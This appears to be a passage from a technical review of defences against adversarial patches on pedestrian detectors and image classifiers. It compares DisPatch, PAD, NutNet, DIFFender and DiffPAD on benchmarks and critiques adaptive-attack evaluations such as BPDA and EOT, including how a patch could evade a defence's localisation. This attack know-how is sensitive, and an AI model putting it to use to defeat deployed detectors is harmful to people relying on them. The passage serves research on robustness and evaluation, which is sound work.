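INRIA-Person is a standard set of photographs for testing pedestrian detectors, with 614 training images and 288 test images. Ma and colleagues put a patch on every person in the test images and compared two convolutional detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, with a transformer, DETR. The patches were AdvPatch, a printable pattern (not the AdvP attack on classifiers); NatPatch, which looks like a natural picture, such as an animal; and AdvTexture, which imitates patterned clothing. The attacker optimises each patch against the detector without considering the defence. The table gives mAP.

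| Detector | Attack | No defence | NutNet | PAD | DisPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | AdvPatch | 0.498 | 0.808 | 0.811 | 0.903 |
| YOLOv3 | NatPatch | 0.707 | 0.746 | 0.819 | 0.840 |
| YOLOv3 | AdvTexture | 0.747 | 0.811 | 0.850 | 0.873 |
| Faster R-CNN | AdvPatch | 0.510 | 0.852 | 0.914 | 0.932 |
| Faster R-CNN | NatPatch | 0.713 | 0.750 | 0.901 | 0.906 |
| Faster R-CNN | AdvTexture | 0.598 | 0.686 | 0.888 | 0.818 |
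| DETR | AdvPatch | 0.656 | 0.861 | 0.889 | 0.932 |
| DETR | NatPatch | 0.877 | 0.899 | 0.886 | 0.925 |
| DETR | AdvTexture | 0.871 | 0.897 | 0.891 | 0.909 |
| Average | | 0.686 | 0.812 | 0.872 | 0.893 |

DisPatch beats NutNet in every row and PAD in every row except AdvTexture on Faster R-CNN, where PAD is seven points better. DisPatch leads PAD by 2.1 points on average, with nearly half of that lead coming from the first row. PAD has higher average recall, 0.681 to 0.667, and higher recall in seven of the nine rows. The choice between DisPatch and PAD therefore depends partly on whether accurate boxes matter.

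Patch size also affects the results. In a separate test on YOLOv3, Ma and colleagues increased the height of AdvPatch by 50%. Without a defence, mAP fell below 0.1, while DisPatch and NutNet both kept it above 0.6. PAD did better than NutNet at the original patch size but worse at the larger one.

These attacks are fairly mild, since the undefended detectors still average 0.686. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports an attack that lowers a detector's mAP on INRIA to 6.95%. Zheng and colleagues also used stronger attacks, and in their tests NutNet and PAD scored almost the same, at 76.5% and 76.1%. Their benchmark doesn't include DisPatch, so the evidence for DisPatch's lead over both comes from the tests by Ma and colleagues.

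### Tests with objects that don't exist

*APRICOT* (2019) introduced the photographs that Ma and colleagues use to test attacks that create false objects. Its printed patches are designed to make one of three detectors report an object from one of ten classes. An untargeted attack succeeds if the detector reports a false object of any class with a confidence above 0.3 that overlaps the patch by at least 0.1. In a targeted attack, the object must also belong to the chosen class. The table gives success rates in per cent over 873 photographs.

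| Defence | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 | 42.4 |
| SAC | 3.0 | 41.1 |
| Jedi | 3.3 | 33.7 |
| NutNet | 3.3 | 25.0 |
| PAD | 1.7 | 33.8 |
| DisPatch | 1.3 | 24.8 |

DisPatch and NutNet are nearly tied on untargeted attacks, differing by about two photographs. NutNet is better by mAP, at 0.050 to DisPatch's 0.070, and has a lower attack success rate on the detector RetinaNet. PAD has the lowest targeted attack success rate on RetinaNet, at 0.7% compared with 1.9% for DisPatch.

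PAD does much better on targeted attacks than on untargeted ones. Ma and colleagues found that it located the patches in their example images, but Faster R-CNN and another detector, SSD, then recognised the blacked-out regions as objects. A detector that mistakes a black rectangle for an object is unlikely to assign it the attacker's chosen class. This would also explain why PAD reduced false detections to zero in the supplement by Zheng and colleagues, where they counted only false detections of people.

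Even with the best defence, about a quarter of the untargeted attacks succeed. Some of these successes may not be caused by the adversarial pattern, because a printed board can resemble a book or a screen. Photographs of the same scenes with a harmless print would show how many occur without the pattern.

### Printed patches on video

To test hiding attacks in the real world, Ma and colleagues printed AdvPatch at 12×12 inches and attached it to a person. They selected 600 frames from video filmed indoors, in outdoor light and in outdoor shadow. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

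| Detector and condition | No defence | NutNet | PAD | DisPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, indoors | 99 | 24 | 39 | 20 |
| YOLOv3, outdoor light | 80 | 23 | 40 | 17 |
| YOLOv3, outdoor shadow | 100 | 27 | 21 | 26 |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 42 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoor light | 43 | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoor shadow | 36 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The attack counts as successful unless the detector finds the person with confidence above 0.9. A person detected at 0.85 therefore counts as hidden, so the attack success rates without a defense overstate how often the detector misses people completely. PAD does best for YOLOv3 in shadow but is much worse than the other defenses in the remaining YOLOv3 conditions.

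Other groups have also found PAD less reliable outside digital tests on INRIA-Person. Zheng and colleagues found that it misidentified people as patches in their physical tests. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that PAD often missed patches in high-resolution driving images and sometimes blacked out buildings behind pedestrians.

### Grid size, sampling steps and time

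The size of the squares has a large effect. The table gives mAP for three grid sizes, averaged over the three detectors. The last column also averages over the three attacks.

| Squares per side | Width of a square | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32 pixels | 0.941 | 0.865 |
| 32 | 16 pixels | 0.951 | 0.893 |
| 64 | 8 pixels | 0.870 | 0.715 |

Larger squares can cover small objects entirely. In one example with 16 squares per side, regeneration damaged a person's head and feet. With 64 squares per side, each square has too little context around it, and the regenerated image has a visible checkerboard pattern. The latent grid may contribute to this pattern, because if the autoencoder shrinks images by a factor of eight, as Stable Diffusion's does, an 8-pixel square is a single latent cell. With 64 squares per side, the defence does more harm than good in six of the nine combinations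 of attack and detector.

The number of sampling steps hardly matters. These figures are for YOLOv3, with times measured on an Nvidia A100 processor.

| Sampling steps | Seconds per image | Clean mAP | mAP under AdvPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.934 | 0.903 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.929 | 0.896 |
| 30 | 1.95 | 0.934 | 0.899 |
| 50 | 3.16 | 0.934 | 0.901 |

Ma and colleagues suggest that a cruder regeneration differs more from the patch, which makes the patch easier to find. But the scores differ by less than a point, so they show only that extra steps are unnecessary, not that fewer steps are better.

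With five steps, regeneration takes 0.28 seconds and the remaining stages take 0.04 seconds. At about three images per second, DisPatch is too slow for driving but usable for searching recorded surveillance video. PAD took over a minute per image in the same tests and about 30 seconds in tests by Zheng and colleagues. Unlike DIFFender, DisPatch can't save time on clean images, because it has to regenerate each image before checking it.

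### Does it have to be a diffusion model?

Ma and colleagues also replaced the diffusion model with a masked autoencoder, a network that predicts the hidden parts of an image from the visible parts without a sequence of denoising steps. On INRIA-Person with YOLOv3, mAP fell by only about 1% and average recall by about 2%. They didn't repeat this small experiment on APRICOT or with other detectors, but the result fits the finding that five steps work as well as 50. DisPatch seems to need a model that can predict a region reasonably well from its surroundings, but not necessarily a diffusion model.

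The repainted content may not need to be realistic either. In their supplement, Zheng and colleagues compare black, grey and inpainted fillings across nine defences and find that the choice makes little difference overall.

Lin, Zhao and colleagues ran a control test that indicates how much repainting could improve detection. YOLOv2's average precision was 0.847 on clean INRIA images, 0.798 when they covered the patch positions with harmless grey squares, and 0.762 when they used NutNet against real patches. At this patch size, perfect localisation would therefore raise NutNet's score by about 0.04, and perfect repainting could add about 0.05 more.

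For patches twice as high, the grey squares alone cut average precision to 0.334, and NutNet scored 0.344. Repainting could in principle help much more at this size, but such a patch can be wider than the person wearing it, so a model that painted over the whole patch would have to generate most of a body.

Diffusion may still have advantages. It beat NutNet's small autoencoder by eight points in the hiding tests, although the two methods differ in much more than the network. Its randomness might also make the defence harder to attack. Ma and colleagues report that DisPatch withstood adaptive attacks, but they give no adaptive results for the masked autoencoder.

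### Work from 2026

Work on protecting detectors has continued both with and without generative models. Diffbias is the closest successor to DisPatch. *NutVLM* (2026) extends NutNet to driving systems that combine vision and language. The extended version of NutNet, called NutNet++, can paint the patch grey or cover it with a warning sign for the model to read.

*AntiStyler*, presented at the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, masks pixels whose style looks random and cleans up the mask with simple filters. It uses no generative model and requires no training. It processes 10 to 12 images per second, at least three times as many as DisPatch, and reports gains of 8 to 15 mAP points under attack. The two methods haven't been run on the same tests, so these gains don't show which is more accurate.

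*ODPure* (2026) uses diffusion against a related threat, in which an attacker has tampered with a detector's training so that a particular pattern triggers an error. A plain white trigger was hard to remove. In one test on COCO, it cut a YOLO detector's mAP to 4.5%. Purification raised this to 44.6%, but the trigger still caused the intended misclassification 62.3% of the time. *ODPure* attributes this to the diffusion model treating what is left of the trigger as part of the scene. DisPatch could have the same problem with plain stickers, because a model that repaints half of a white square from the other half will probably paint it white again.

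## Attacks designed with knowledge of the defence

An adaptive attack optimises the patch against the whole system, including the defence. A successful attack shows that the defence has a weakness, but a failed one doesn't rule out a weakness, because the attacker may have missed a patch that works. Accuracy under any given attack is therefore an upper limit on accuracy under the best possible attack.

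Most attackers search for patches by following gradients. They calculate how a small change to each patch pixel would affect the classifier's error, then change the pixels accordingly. Diffusion defences make this calculation difficult, but that doesn't in itself stop a patch from working.

### Why the gradient is hard to obtain

Let g be the defence, ω the random noise it draws and f the classifier. The classifier receives g(x_adv, ω), and the attacker wants to increase its loss L. The chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

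∂L/∂x_adv = J_gᵀ · ∂L/∂g

The second factor, ∂L/∂g, is how much each pixel the classifier receives affects the loss, and computing it takes one backward pass through the classifier. J_g, the Jacobian of the defence, is how much each output pixel changes with each input pixel. The attacker uses only the entries for input pixels inside the patch.

A hard threshold makes many gradients zero, as happens with DIFFender's mask during prompt tuning. DiffPAD has several similar steps, since it counts marked pixels, picks the best window and skips images with an error below 62. DisPatch also has one, which assigns every pixel to one of two clusters.

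Randomness also makes these attacks harder. Each run draws new noise, so the gradient may point in a different direction from one run to the next.

The third obstacle is the number of steps. Computing an exact gradient requires storing or recomputing the intermediate results of every pass through the noise predictor, and DIFFender may need 106 passes for a flagged image. *ADBM* (2024), a study of purification, cites memory limits as the reason DiffPure's full gradient is hard to compute.

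This last obstacle should matter less for patch defences. When DIFFender's mask covers the whole patch, the patch can influence the result only through the mask, so an attacker needs only the gradient of localisation. That takes six passes, but they run in parallel, so the chain is one pass deep. DiffPAD's localisation has a chain of 20 passes, and DisPatch's regeneration has a chain of five.

### Substitutes for the missing slopes

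Evaluators have a standard tool for each obstacle. BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) runs the real defence forwards but replaces J_g with the derivatives of a simpler function, usually the identity, which returns its input unchanged. The attacker then computes ∂L/∂g at the defended image and applies it directly to the patch. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), using BPDA on purification assumes that purified images are close to clean ones.

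The straight-through estimator applies the same idea to a single threshold, treating its slope as 1 on the backward pass. This slope has the right sign, since a higher value makes a cell more likely to be marked, but the wrong size. A cell just above the threshold receives the same slope as one far above it, even though a small change could flip only the first.

EOT (expectation over transformation) deals with randomness by averaging the gradient over n runs with different noise:

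ḡ = (1/n) Σ ∂L(f(g(x_adv, ω_i))) / ∂x_adv

If the true average gradient at a pixel is 1 and single runs scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5, one run gives the right sign 58% of the time. Averaging 20 runs raises this to 81%, and averaging 100 runs raises it to 98%.

At DIFFender's measured speed, averaging over 20 runs per iteration would lengthen a 100-iteration attack on 512 images from nearly five days to about 95, not counting the backward passes. Attacking only the localisation step would take much less computation. Each localisation run needs six forward passes, so 20 runs in each of 100 iterations would need 12,000, slightly more than the 10,600 needed for 100 single runs of the complete defence.

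### How an attack can miss a working patch

A simplified example shows what happens if the substitute slopes are wrong. Suppose the attacker can adjust only the contrast of a patch, from 0 to 10. The defence marks and repaints any patch with a contrast above 4, and an unmarked patch misleads the classifier if its contrast is above 3. Any contrast between 3 and 4 therefore beats the defence.

The attacker starts with a patch contrast of 8 and uses BPDA with the identity. The defence repaints the patch, and the classifier labels the image correctly. The gradient shows how to change the repainted area to confuse the classifier, but the attacker can only change the patch underneath. If the gradient happens to point towards more contrast, the attacker moves to 8.5 and then to 9, and the defence repaints the patch each time. After 100 iterations the attack has failed, even though a successful patch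 exists.

The same problem is visible in the formula for a pixel inside the patch. If δ is the attacker's value, r the repainted value and M the mask, the output is (1 − M)δ + M·r, and its slope is

(1 − M) + M · ∂r/∂δ + (r − δ) · ∂M/∂δ

When the mask covers the whole patch, M is 1 and the first term vanishes. For a fixed mask, r doesn't depend on the patch, so the second term vanishes too. Only the effect through the mask remains, including an additional term because changing the mask also changes r. The identity replaces the whole expression with 1. It therefore adds a slope through the first two terms, where the true slope is zero, and omits the slope through the mask, which is the only one that could help the attacker avoid detection.

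An evaluator can avoid this by passing gradients through the localisation stage with a straight-through estimator at the threshold. In the example, the attacker would then learn that lower contrast makes marking less likely.

### The lesson from JPEG compression

JPEG compression did well against fixed AdvP patches (74.9% on ConvNeXt) but failed against adaptive ones (0.4% on Inception-v3), which shows that a defence's results on fixed patches can be a poor guide to how it handles adaptive attacks.

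BPDA works particularly well against JPEG compression because compression changes each pixel only slightly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares how different defences alter clean images. Compression and simple blurring leave the images nearly unchanged, while diffusion purifiers make larger structural changes. The paper concludes that this is why BPDA is much less effective against diffusion.

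The collapse of JPEG therefore shows that the attack works when its approximation is good, but not that the same attack is a hard test for DIFFender. Kang and colleagues attribute the collapse of JPEG and similar methods to how easily attackers can obtain their gradients. Fu and colleagues suggest that gradients are easier to approximate for slight changes to the whole image than for drastic local ones. Both explanations concern how well the attack works rather than how well the defence removes a patch. By the same reasoning, methods that mask part of the image may score highly partly because their gradients are hard to approximate.

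DiffPure is also a diffusion purifier, but its accuracy under adaptive AdvP is only 10.5%. It leaves the patch's pattern in place, so the identity function roughly approximates the purifier inside the patch, where the attacker needs the approximation to hold. DIFFender instead replaces the patch region.

### The test of DIFFender

Kang and colleagues attacked DIFFender with BPDA for 100 iterations, adding a straight-through estimator at the threshold. This suits the defence better than the identity alone, because it can carry information about the mask. But they don't specify which function BPDA substitutes for the denoising steps, so it is unclear how good that information was.

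One version of the paper states that the attack combined EOT with BPDA because diffusion is random, but the journal version by Wei, Kang and colleagues describes the attack without mentioning EOT. Both report the same scores for every defence under AdvP and LaVAN, so they probably describe the same experiment, and the omission may be editorial. Neither states how many runs the attack averaged, which matters because averaging only two would still count as EOT but would remove little of the noise.

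Some of the results suggest that the attack was far from the strongest possible. With DIFFender, Swin-S classifies 94.5% of images correctly under adaptive AdvP and 93.8% with no patch. The difference is four images (484 correct against 480), which is well within chance, and an attack with no effect would have given about the same result. LaVAN had more effect, especially on Inception-v3, where it reduced accuracy by nearly 20 points.

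The results for different patch sizes also suggest that the attacker's search is missing better patches. On Inception-v3, DIFFender's accuracy rises slightly as the patch grows from 0.5% to 5% of the image. In a digital attack, a larger patch can contain a smaller one and copy the original scene into the space around it, so the best large patch must be at least as harmful as the best small patch inside the same area. The differences are only a few images each, but accuracy doesn't fall even when the attacker gets ten times the area. SAC shows the same pattern, so the problem isn't limited to diffusion.

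Wei, Kang and colleagues label two of the four attacks, GDPA and RHDE, as non-adaptive. This is an important gap for RHDE because its search needs no gradient, so an evaluator could run it against the defended classifier without approximating the threshold or the long diffusion process. Random outputs would make the search noisier, but repeated queries would compensate. DIFFender already performs worst against RHDE, and an adaptive version could lower its accuracy further.

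How much DIFFender's randomness protects it depends on how many runs an attacker can average. A simple check would be to increase the number of runs until accuracy stops falling, and to do the same with the number of iterations.

### The test of DiffPAD

Fu and colleagues report that DiffPAD keeps Inception-v3's accuracy at 90.0% under adaptive AdvP and 88.3% under adaptive LaVAN. Their attacks use BPDA and assume that the defence's output equals the clean input. Taken literally, this assumption would make the output independent of the patch, so the gradient with respect to the patch would be zero. They therefore presumably treated the defence as the identity function on the backward pass.

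The identity function is a poor approximation of DiffPAD, for the reason the slope formula gives. Fu and colleagues don't mention a straight-through estimator for the thresholds or any gradient through the pixel count and the window search. If the attack used neither, it couldn't directly optimise the patch to avoid detection. They don't mention EOT either, although they average DiffPAD's accuracy over three runs.

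Fu and colleagues also ran the adaptive attack for only 100 iterations, compared with 500 for their fixed patches. They may have chosen 100 to match the DIFFender test, but deceiving the classifier and the defence together is harder than deceiving the classifier alone and would normally need more iterations. They publish no results for fixed patches on Inception-v3, so there is no way to tell whether adapting the attack made it stronger.

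DiffPAD scored 88.3% under LaVAN and DIFFender 71.9%, but these results come from separate experiments. Fu and colleagues ran their own attack on DiffPAD and copied every other score, including the undefended accuracies, from the DIFFender paper. The images differ, and the strength of the attacks may too. Dutta and Zhang also found DiffPAD ahead under LaVAN, but they used fixed patches, so their test doesn't show which defence does better against attacks designed with knowledge of it.

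The adaptive test also leaves out attacks that use knowledge of DiffPAD but no gradients, such as two separate stickers or a patch too faint to raise the error above 62.

### The test of DisPatch

Ma and colleagues built their adaptive attack by adding a second term to the loss:

L = L_attack + α · L_DisPatch

L_attack is the usual loss for hiding a person from the detector. L_DisPatch is the average colour distance between the patch and its regenerated version. A patch that minimises this distance barely changes when regenerated, so DisPatch should leave it in place. The weight α sets how much L_DisPatch counts, and at α = 0 the patch is optimised without regard to the defence. The table gives YOLOv3's mAP on INRIA-Person, where a lower score means a stronger attack.

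| α | AdvPatch, no defence | AdvPatch, DisPatch | NatPatch, no defence | NatPatch, DisPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.498 | 0.903 | 0.707 | 0.840 |
| 0.5 | 0.761 | 0.908 | 0.765 | 0.845 |
| 1 | 0.802 | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.864 |
| 5 | 0.857 | 0.904 | 0.826 | 0.868 |

All six adaptive attacks do slightly less damage to the defended detector than the corresponding attack that ignores the defence. An attacker can always return to that stronger attack by setting α to zero, so these results don't lower the upper bound on DisPatch's accuracy under attack.

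The added term also made the patches much weaker. YOLOv3 scores 0.910 on clean images, and AdvPatch normally lowers that by 0.412. With the added term, the drop is 0.149 at α = 0.5, nearly two-thirds smaller, and 0.053 at α = 5. Evasion partly worked, since DisPatch marked fewer regions in the example masks as α increased, but the patches were by then doing little harm. Ma and colleagues tried no value between 0 and 0.5, where the balance between evasion and damage might be better for the attacker.

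They attribute the failure to a conflict between the two goals. During training, the inner product of the two gradients was negative in almost every iteration, so a step that helped one goal tended to hurt the other. The losses hadn't converged after 5,000 iterations.

A negative inner product is weak evidence that the two goals are incompatible. At a minimum of the combined loss, the gradient is zero, so ∇L_attack = −α∇L_DisPatch. The inner product there is −α‖∇L_DisPatch‖², which is negative unless both gradients vanish. The same would happen with any two goals with different optima, even if a good compromise existed. The size of the trade-off is more informative than the sign of the inner product, and the table shows that the trade-off was large for this evasion term.

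The L_DisPatch term may also be stricter than evasion requires. DisPatch replaces a pixel only if its distance falls in the higher of two clusters, so a patch can avoid replacement by changing no more than other parts of the image. L_DisPatch keeps pushing the distance towards zero even after the patch meets this condition.

Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who knows both the detector and the defence, but they don't describe an attack on the full pipeline. They call L_attack the original loss, which implies that it measures the patched image's effect on the undefended detector. An end-to-end attack would instead measure the effect of DisPatch's final output on the detector, so it could find patches that are harmless to the undefended detector but cause errors after regeneration.

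This possibility matters more for DisPatch than for DIFFender. DisPatch repaints each half of the checkerboard using the other half as context, so the attacker's pixels influence the regenerated patch. Each run takes five sampling steps, so computing the gradient through both runs should be feasible. Until someone tries this, the results show only that the tested way of keeping a patch unchanged is a poor attack.

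### What stronger attacks did to purification

Purification has a longer history of adaptive testing. The original DiffPure paper reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, but according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, a later, more comprehensive evaluation found that the gains from diffusion had been overestimated. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* analysed the test methods then in use and recommended a more reliable procedure.

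*ADBM* built on that work. Its attack computes the full gradient with gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them all. It also uses many iterations and EOT runs. Under this attack, DiffPure's robust accuracy was between 41.0% and 45.8%, depending on the sampling method and the number of reverse steps. The set-up differs from the original one, so the attack may not account for the whole drop. *ADBM* describes such tests as demanding but worthwhile because they help avoid a false sense of security.

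The amount of noise also affects how hard purification is to attack. *DiffAttack* (2023) tested different diffusion lengths on CIFAR-10 against attacks that changed each colour value by at most 8/255. A moderate length did best. Short processes were vulnerable because their gradients are easier to compute, and long ones damaged the images so much that accuracy fell. *Beyond Classification* (2025) reports that low-noise diffusion became much less effective when attackers included diffusion in their optimisation, while high-noise diffusion remained effective against every attack in the study.

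Other researchers have asked whether purification removes the attack at all. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests a deterministic setting, in which the attacker knows the random noise the defence will draw. It concludes that purification works mainly because randomness keeps attackers from finding effective directions, and that diffusion models cannot remove the harmful change. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* partly supports this conclusion. Its response maps suggest that purification seldom restores the original response and more often suppresses or redirects the change.

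The low-frequency attack in *DiffBreak* produced the most severe result. It makes broad, smooth changes and uses a measure of perceptual similarity to keep the image looking natural. According to *TARO* (2026), standard denoisers have difficulty removing such changes because the changes stay close to the statistics of natural images. In *TARO*'s tests on CIFAR-10, with EOT over 20 runs, the attack reduced robust accuracy to 0.0% for both one-step denoising and a version of DiffPure. *TARO*'s own diffusion-based method and another called AAOpt remained substantially more accurate.

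### What carries over to patches

The percentages for purification don't apply to DIFFender and DiffPAD. Purification has to clean the whole image while keeping the content of each pixel, whereas DIFFender and DiffPAD can discard a patch if they find all of it.

DiffPure's measurement problems also apply to DIFFender and DiffPAD, which have the same randomness and add thresholds that block the gradient completely. Their adaptive tests used the kind of approximations that made purification look stronger than it was. DiffPure's history is a good reason not to treat their scores of 88.3% and 90.0% as final, though it doesn't show how far those scores would fall under stronger attacks.

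*DiffAttack*'s finding about short processes is relevant to DIFFender's localisation, because one-step predictions make the exact gradient much easier to compute. An evaluator could reproduce the deterministic setting just as easily by giving the attacker the noise used for all three difference maps. If accuracy were much lower than in the normal test, it would mean that the defence depended heavily on randomness.

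The low-frequency attack suggests a different weakness in DIFFender, which finds regions that the diffusion model reconstructs inconsistently. The model should reconstruct a smooth, natural-looking patch much the same way each time, so the patch might produce almost no signal in the difference map. But *TARO*'s results are for changes to whole images, and it is an open question whether a smooth patch covering 5% of an ImageNet photograph could still mislead the classifier.

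### Fooling two models at once

An attacker who knows the defence needs a patch that changes the target model's output but that the diffusion model treats as an ordinary part of the scene. The patterns that best fool a classifier tend to look unlike anything in a photograph, so making the patch more natural usually makes it less effective.

The DisPatch results show the trade-off in making a patch look natural, even without an adaptive attack. On all three detectors, NatPatch, which looks like an ordinary picture, does less damage than AdvPatch when there is no defence but more when DisPatch is on. On YOLOv3, DisPatch repairs about 98% of the damage from AdvPatch but only 66% of the damage from NatPatch.

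The trade-off isn't always severe. Almost all of Dutta and Zhang's IAP patches got past DIFFender and DiffPAD, although they weren't designed against either defence. But the attacker fits each patch to a particular photograph, which requires access to the image file. The trade-off is probably more severe for printed patches, because they have to work from many angles and against many backgrounds.

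A better diffusion model would also have limits. A printed photograph of a toaster, placed on a kitchen table, may make a classifier label the image "toaster". Such a photograph is plausible in a natural image, so even a perfect model of natural images would provide no basis for repainting it.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that natural-looking patches are hard to defend against because of the data distribution. Many earlier defences had instead assumed that patches contain unusually high frequencies, meaning rapid changes between neighbouring pixels. Training existing defences on Zheng and colleagues' more varied collection of patches raised average precision by a mean of 15.09%. This remedy suits methods that learn from example patches, which DIFFender can do through prompt tuning. DiffPAD and DisPatch have no equivalent step.

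Some defences handle natural-looking patches well without a generative model. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) combines frequency analysis of images with adversarial training, in which the detector learns from attacked images. It reports an average precision of at least 89.62% against several natural patches. Unlike the diffusion defences, this training changes the detector.

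### Evidence from outside groups

The independent tests of DIFFender and DiffPAD on classifiers used patches made without regard to the defence. Zheng and colleagues' benchmark for object detectors, which includes DIFFender, comes closest to an independent adaptive evaluation. They found that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences, but that defences with complex or random models, or based on properties common to all patches, were relatively robust.

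This is encouraging for diffusion methods but hard to interpret. Complexity and randomness also make gradients unreliable, so these defences could look more robust simply because the attacks on them were weaker.

The benchmark's results for fixed patches are also relevant to informed attackers, because an attacker who can't compute a gradient can still try several ready-made patches and keep the one that works best against the defence. The table compares average precision for people, in per cent, averaged over all attacks and under the most damaging one.

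| Detector | Defence | Average over attacks | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | DIFFender | 69.2 | 48.7 |
| YOLOv3 | PAD | 86.7 | 76.9 |
| YOLOv3 | NutNet | 85.4 | 81.2 |
| Deformable DETR | DIFFender | 36.8 | 12.0 |
| Deformable DETR | PAD | 66.9 | 53.7 |
| Deformable DETR | NutNet | 66.6 | 55.8 |

When the attacker chooses the best patch, average precision drops by about 20 to 25 points with DIFFender, compared with 4 to 13 with the other two defences. DIFFender then gives little protection on Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, though the original code might do better than the partly rebuilt version in the benchmark.

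Some attackers will not know which defence is in use. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* describes non-adaptive attacks as weaker but more realistic, and reports them alongside its adaptive tests. Fixed patches are a reasonable test for a secret defence against stickers downloaded from the internet. A method built on Stable Diffusion or another public model is harder to keep secret, because an attacker can download the same weights and may lack only the learned prompts.

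### Defences with a guarantee

Certified defences avoid the problem of imperfect attacks by proving that no patch within certain limits can change the model's answer. Their certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy under any permitted attack, while the scores for DIFFender, DiffPAD and DisPatch are upper limits that a stronger attack could reduce.

One approach limits how many of a network's internal features a patch can affect. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, many provable defences follow PatchGuard, which uses a convolutional network with small receptive fields, so each feature depends on only a small part of the image. If the patch is p pixels wide, each feature covers r pixels and neighbouring features are s pixels apart, the patch can affect at most (p + r − 1)/s features in each direction, rounded up. With p = 32, r = 17 and s = 8, that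 is 6 in each direction, or 36 of the 784 features in a 28×28 grid. PatchGuard then combines the features in a way that limits how much this small group can change the result.

PatchCleanser works with ordinary classifiers. It uses a set of masks large enough that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely. The method has two rounds:

1. Classify the image once with each mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
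2. Otherwise, take each masked image whose answer differs from the majority and add every possible second mask. If the answer never changes, return it. If no image passes this test, return the majority answer.

PatchCleanser's guarantee covers any image that, before an attack, the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks. If an attacker adds a patch to such an image, one mask covers the patch completely, and the classifier is then right whatever second mask is added. The first round therefore can't be unanimous for a wrong answer. A wrong minority answer fails the second round, because adding the mask that covers the patch corrects it. PatchCleanser therefore returns the right answer, either as a minority answer that passes the second round or as the majority answer left after the wrong ones are rejected. The proof doesn't depend on gradients, so a better search for patches can't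 get around the guarantee.

With 36 masks, PatchCleanser classifies an image 36 times even when all the predictions agree, and checking the guarantee for one image takes 666 classifications. The classifier also has to recognise an object with two parts of the image masked. Larger patches require larger masks, so fewer images qualify for the guarantee.

Zheng and colleagues note that certified defences are limited to a patch size and a number of patches fixed in advance. ObjectSeeker's guarantee, for example, covers only one patch per image. Ma and colleagues put a patch on every person, so ObjectSeeker's failure in their tests doesn't contradict the guarantee. In those tests, Faster R-CNN scored 0.184 under AdvPatch with ObjectSeeker and 0.510 without it. ObjectSeeker also lowers mAP on clean images, from 0.963 to 0.886 for Faster R-CNN and from 0.945 to 0.916 for DETR.
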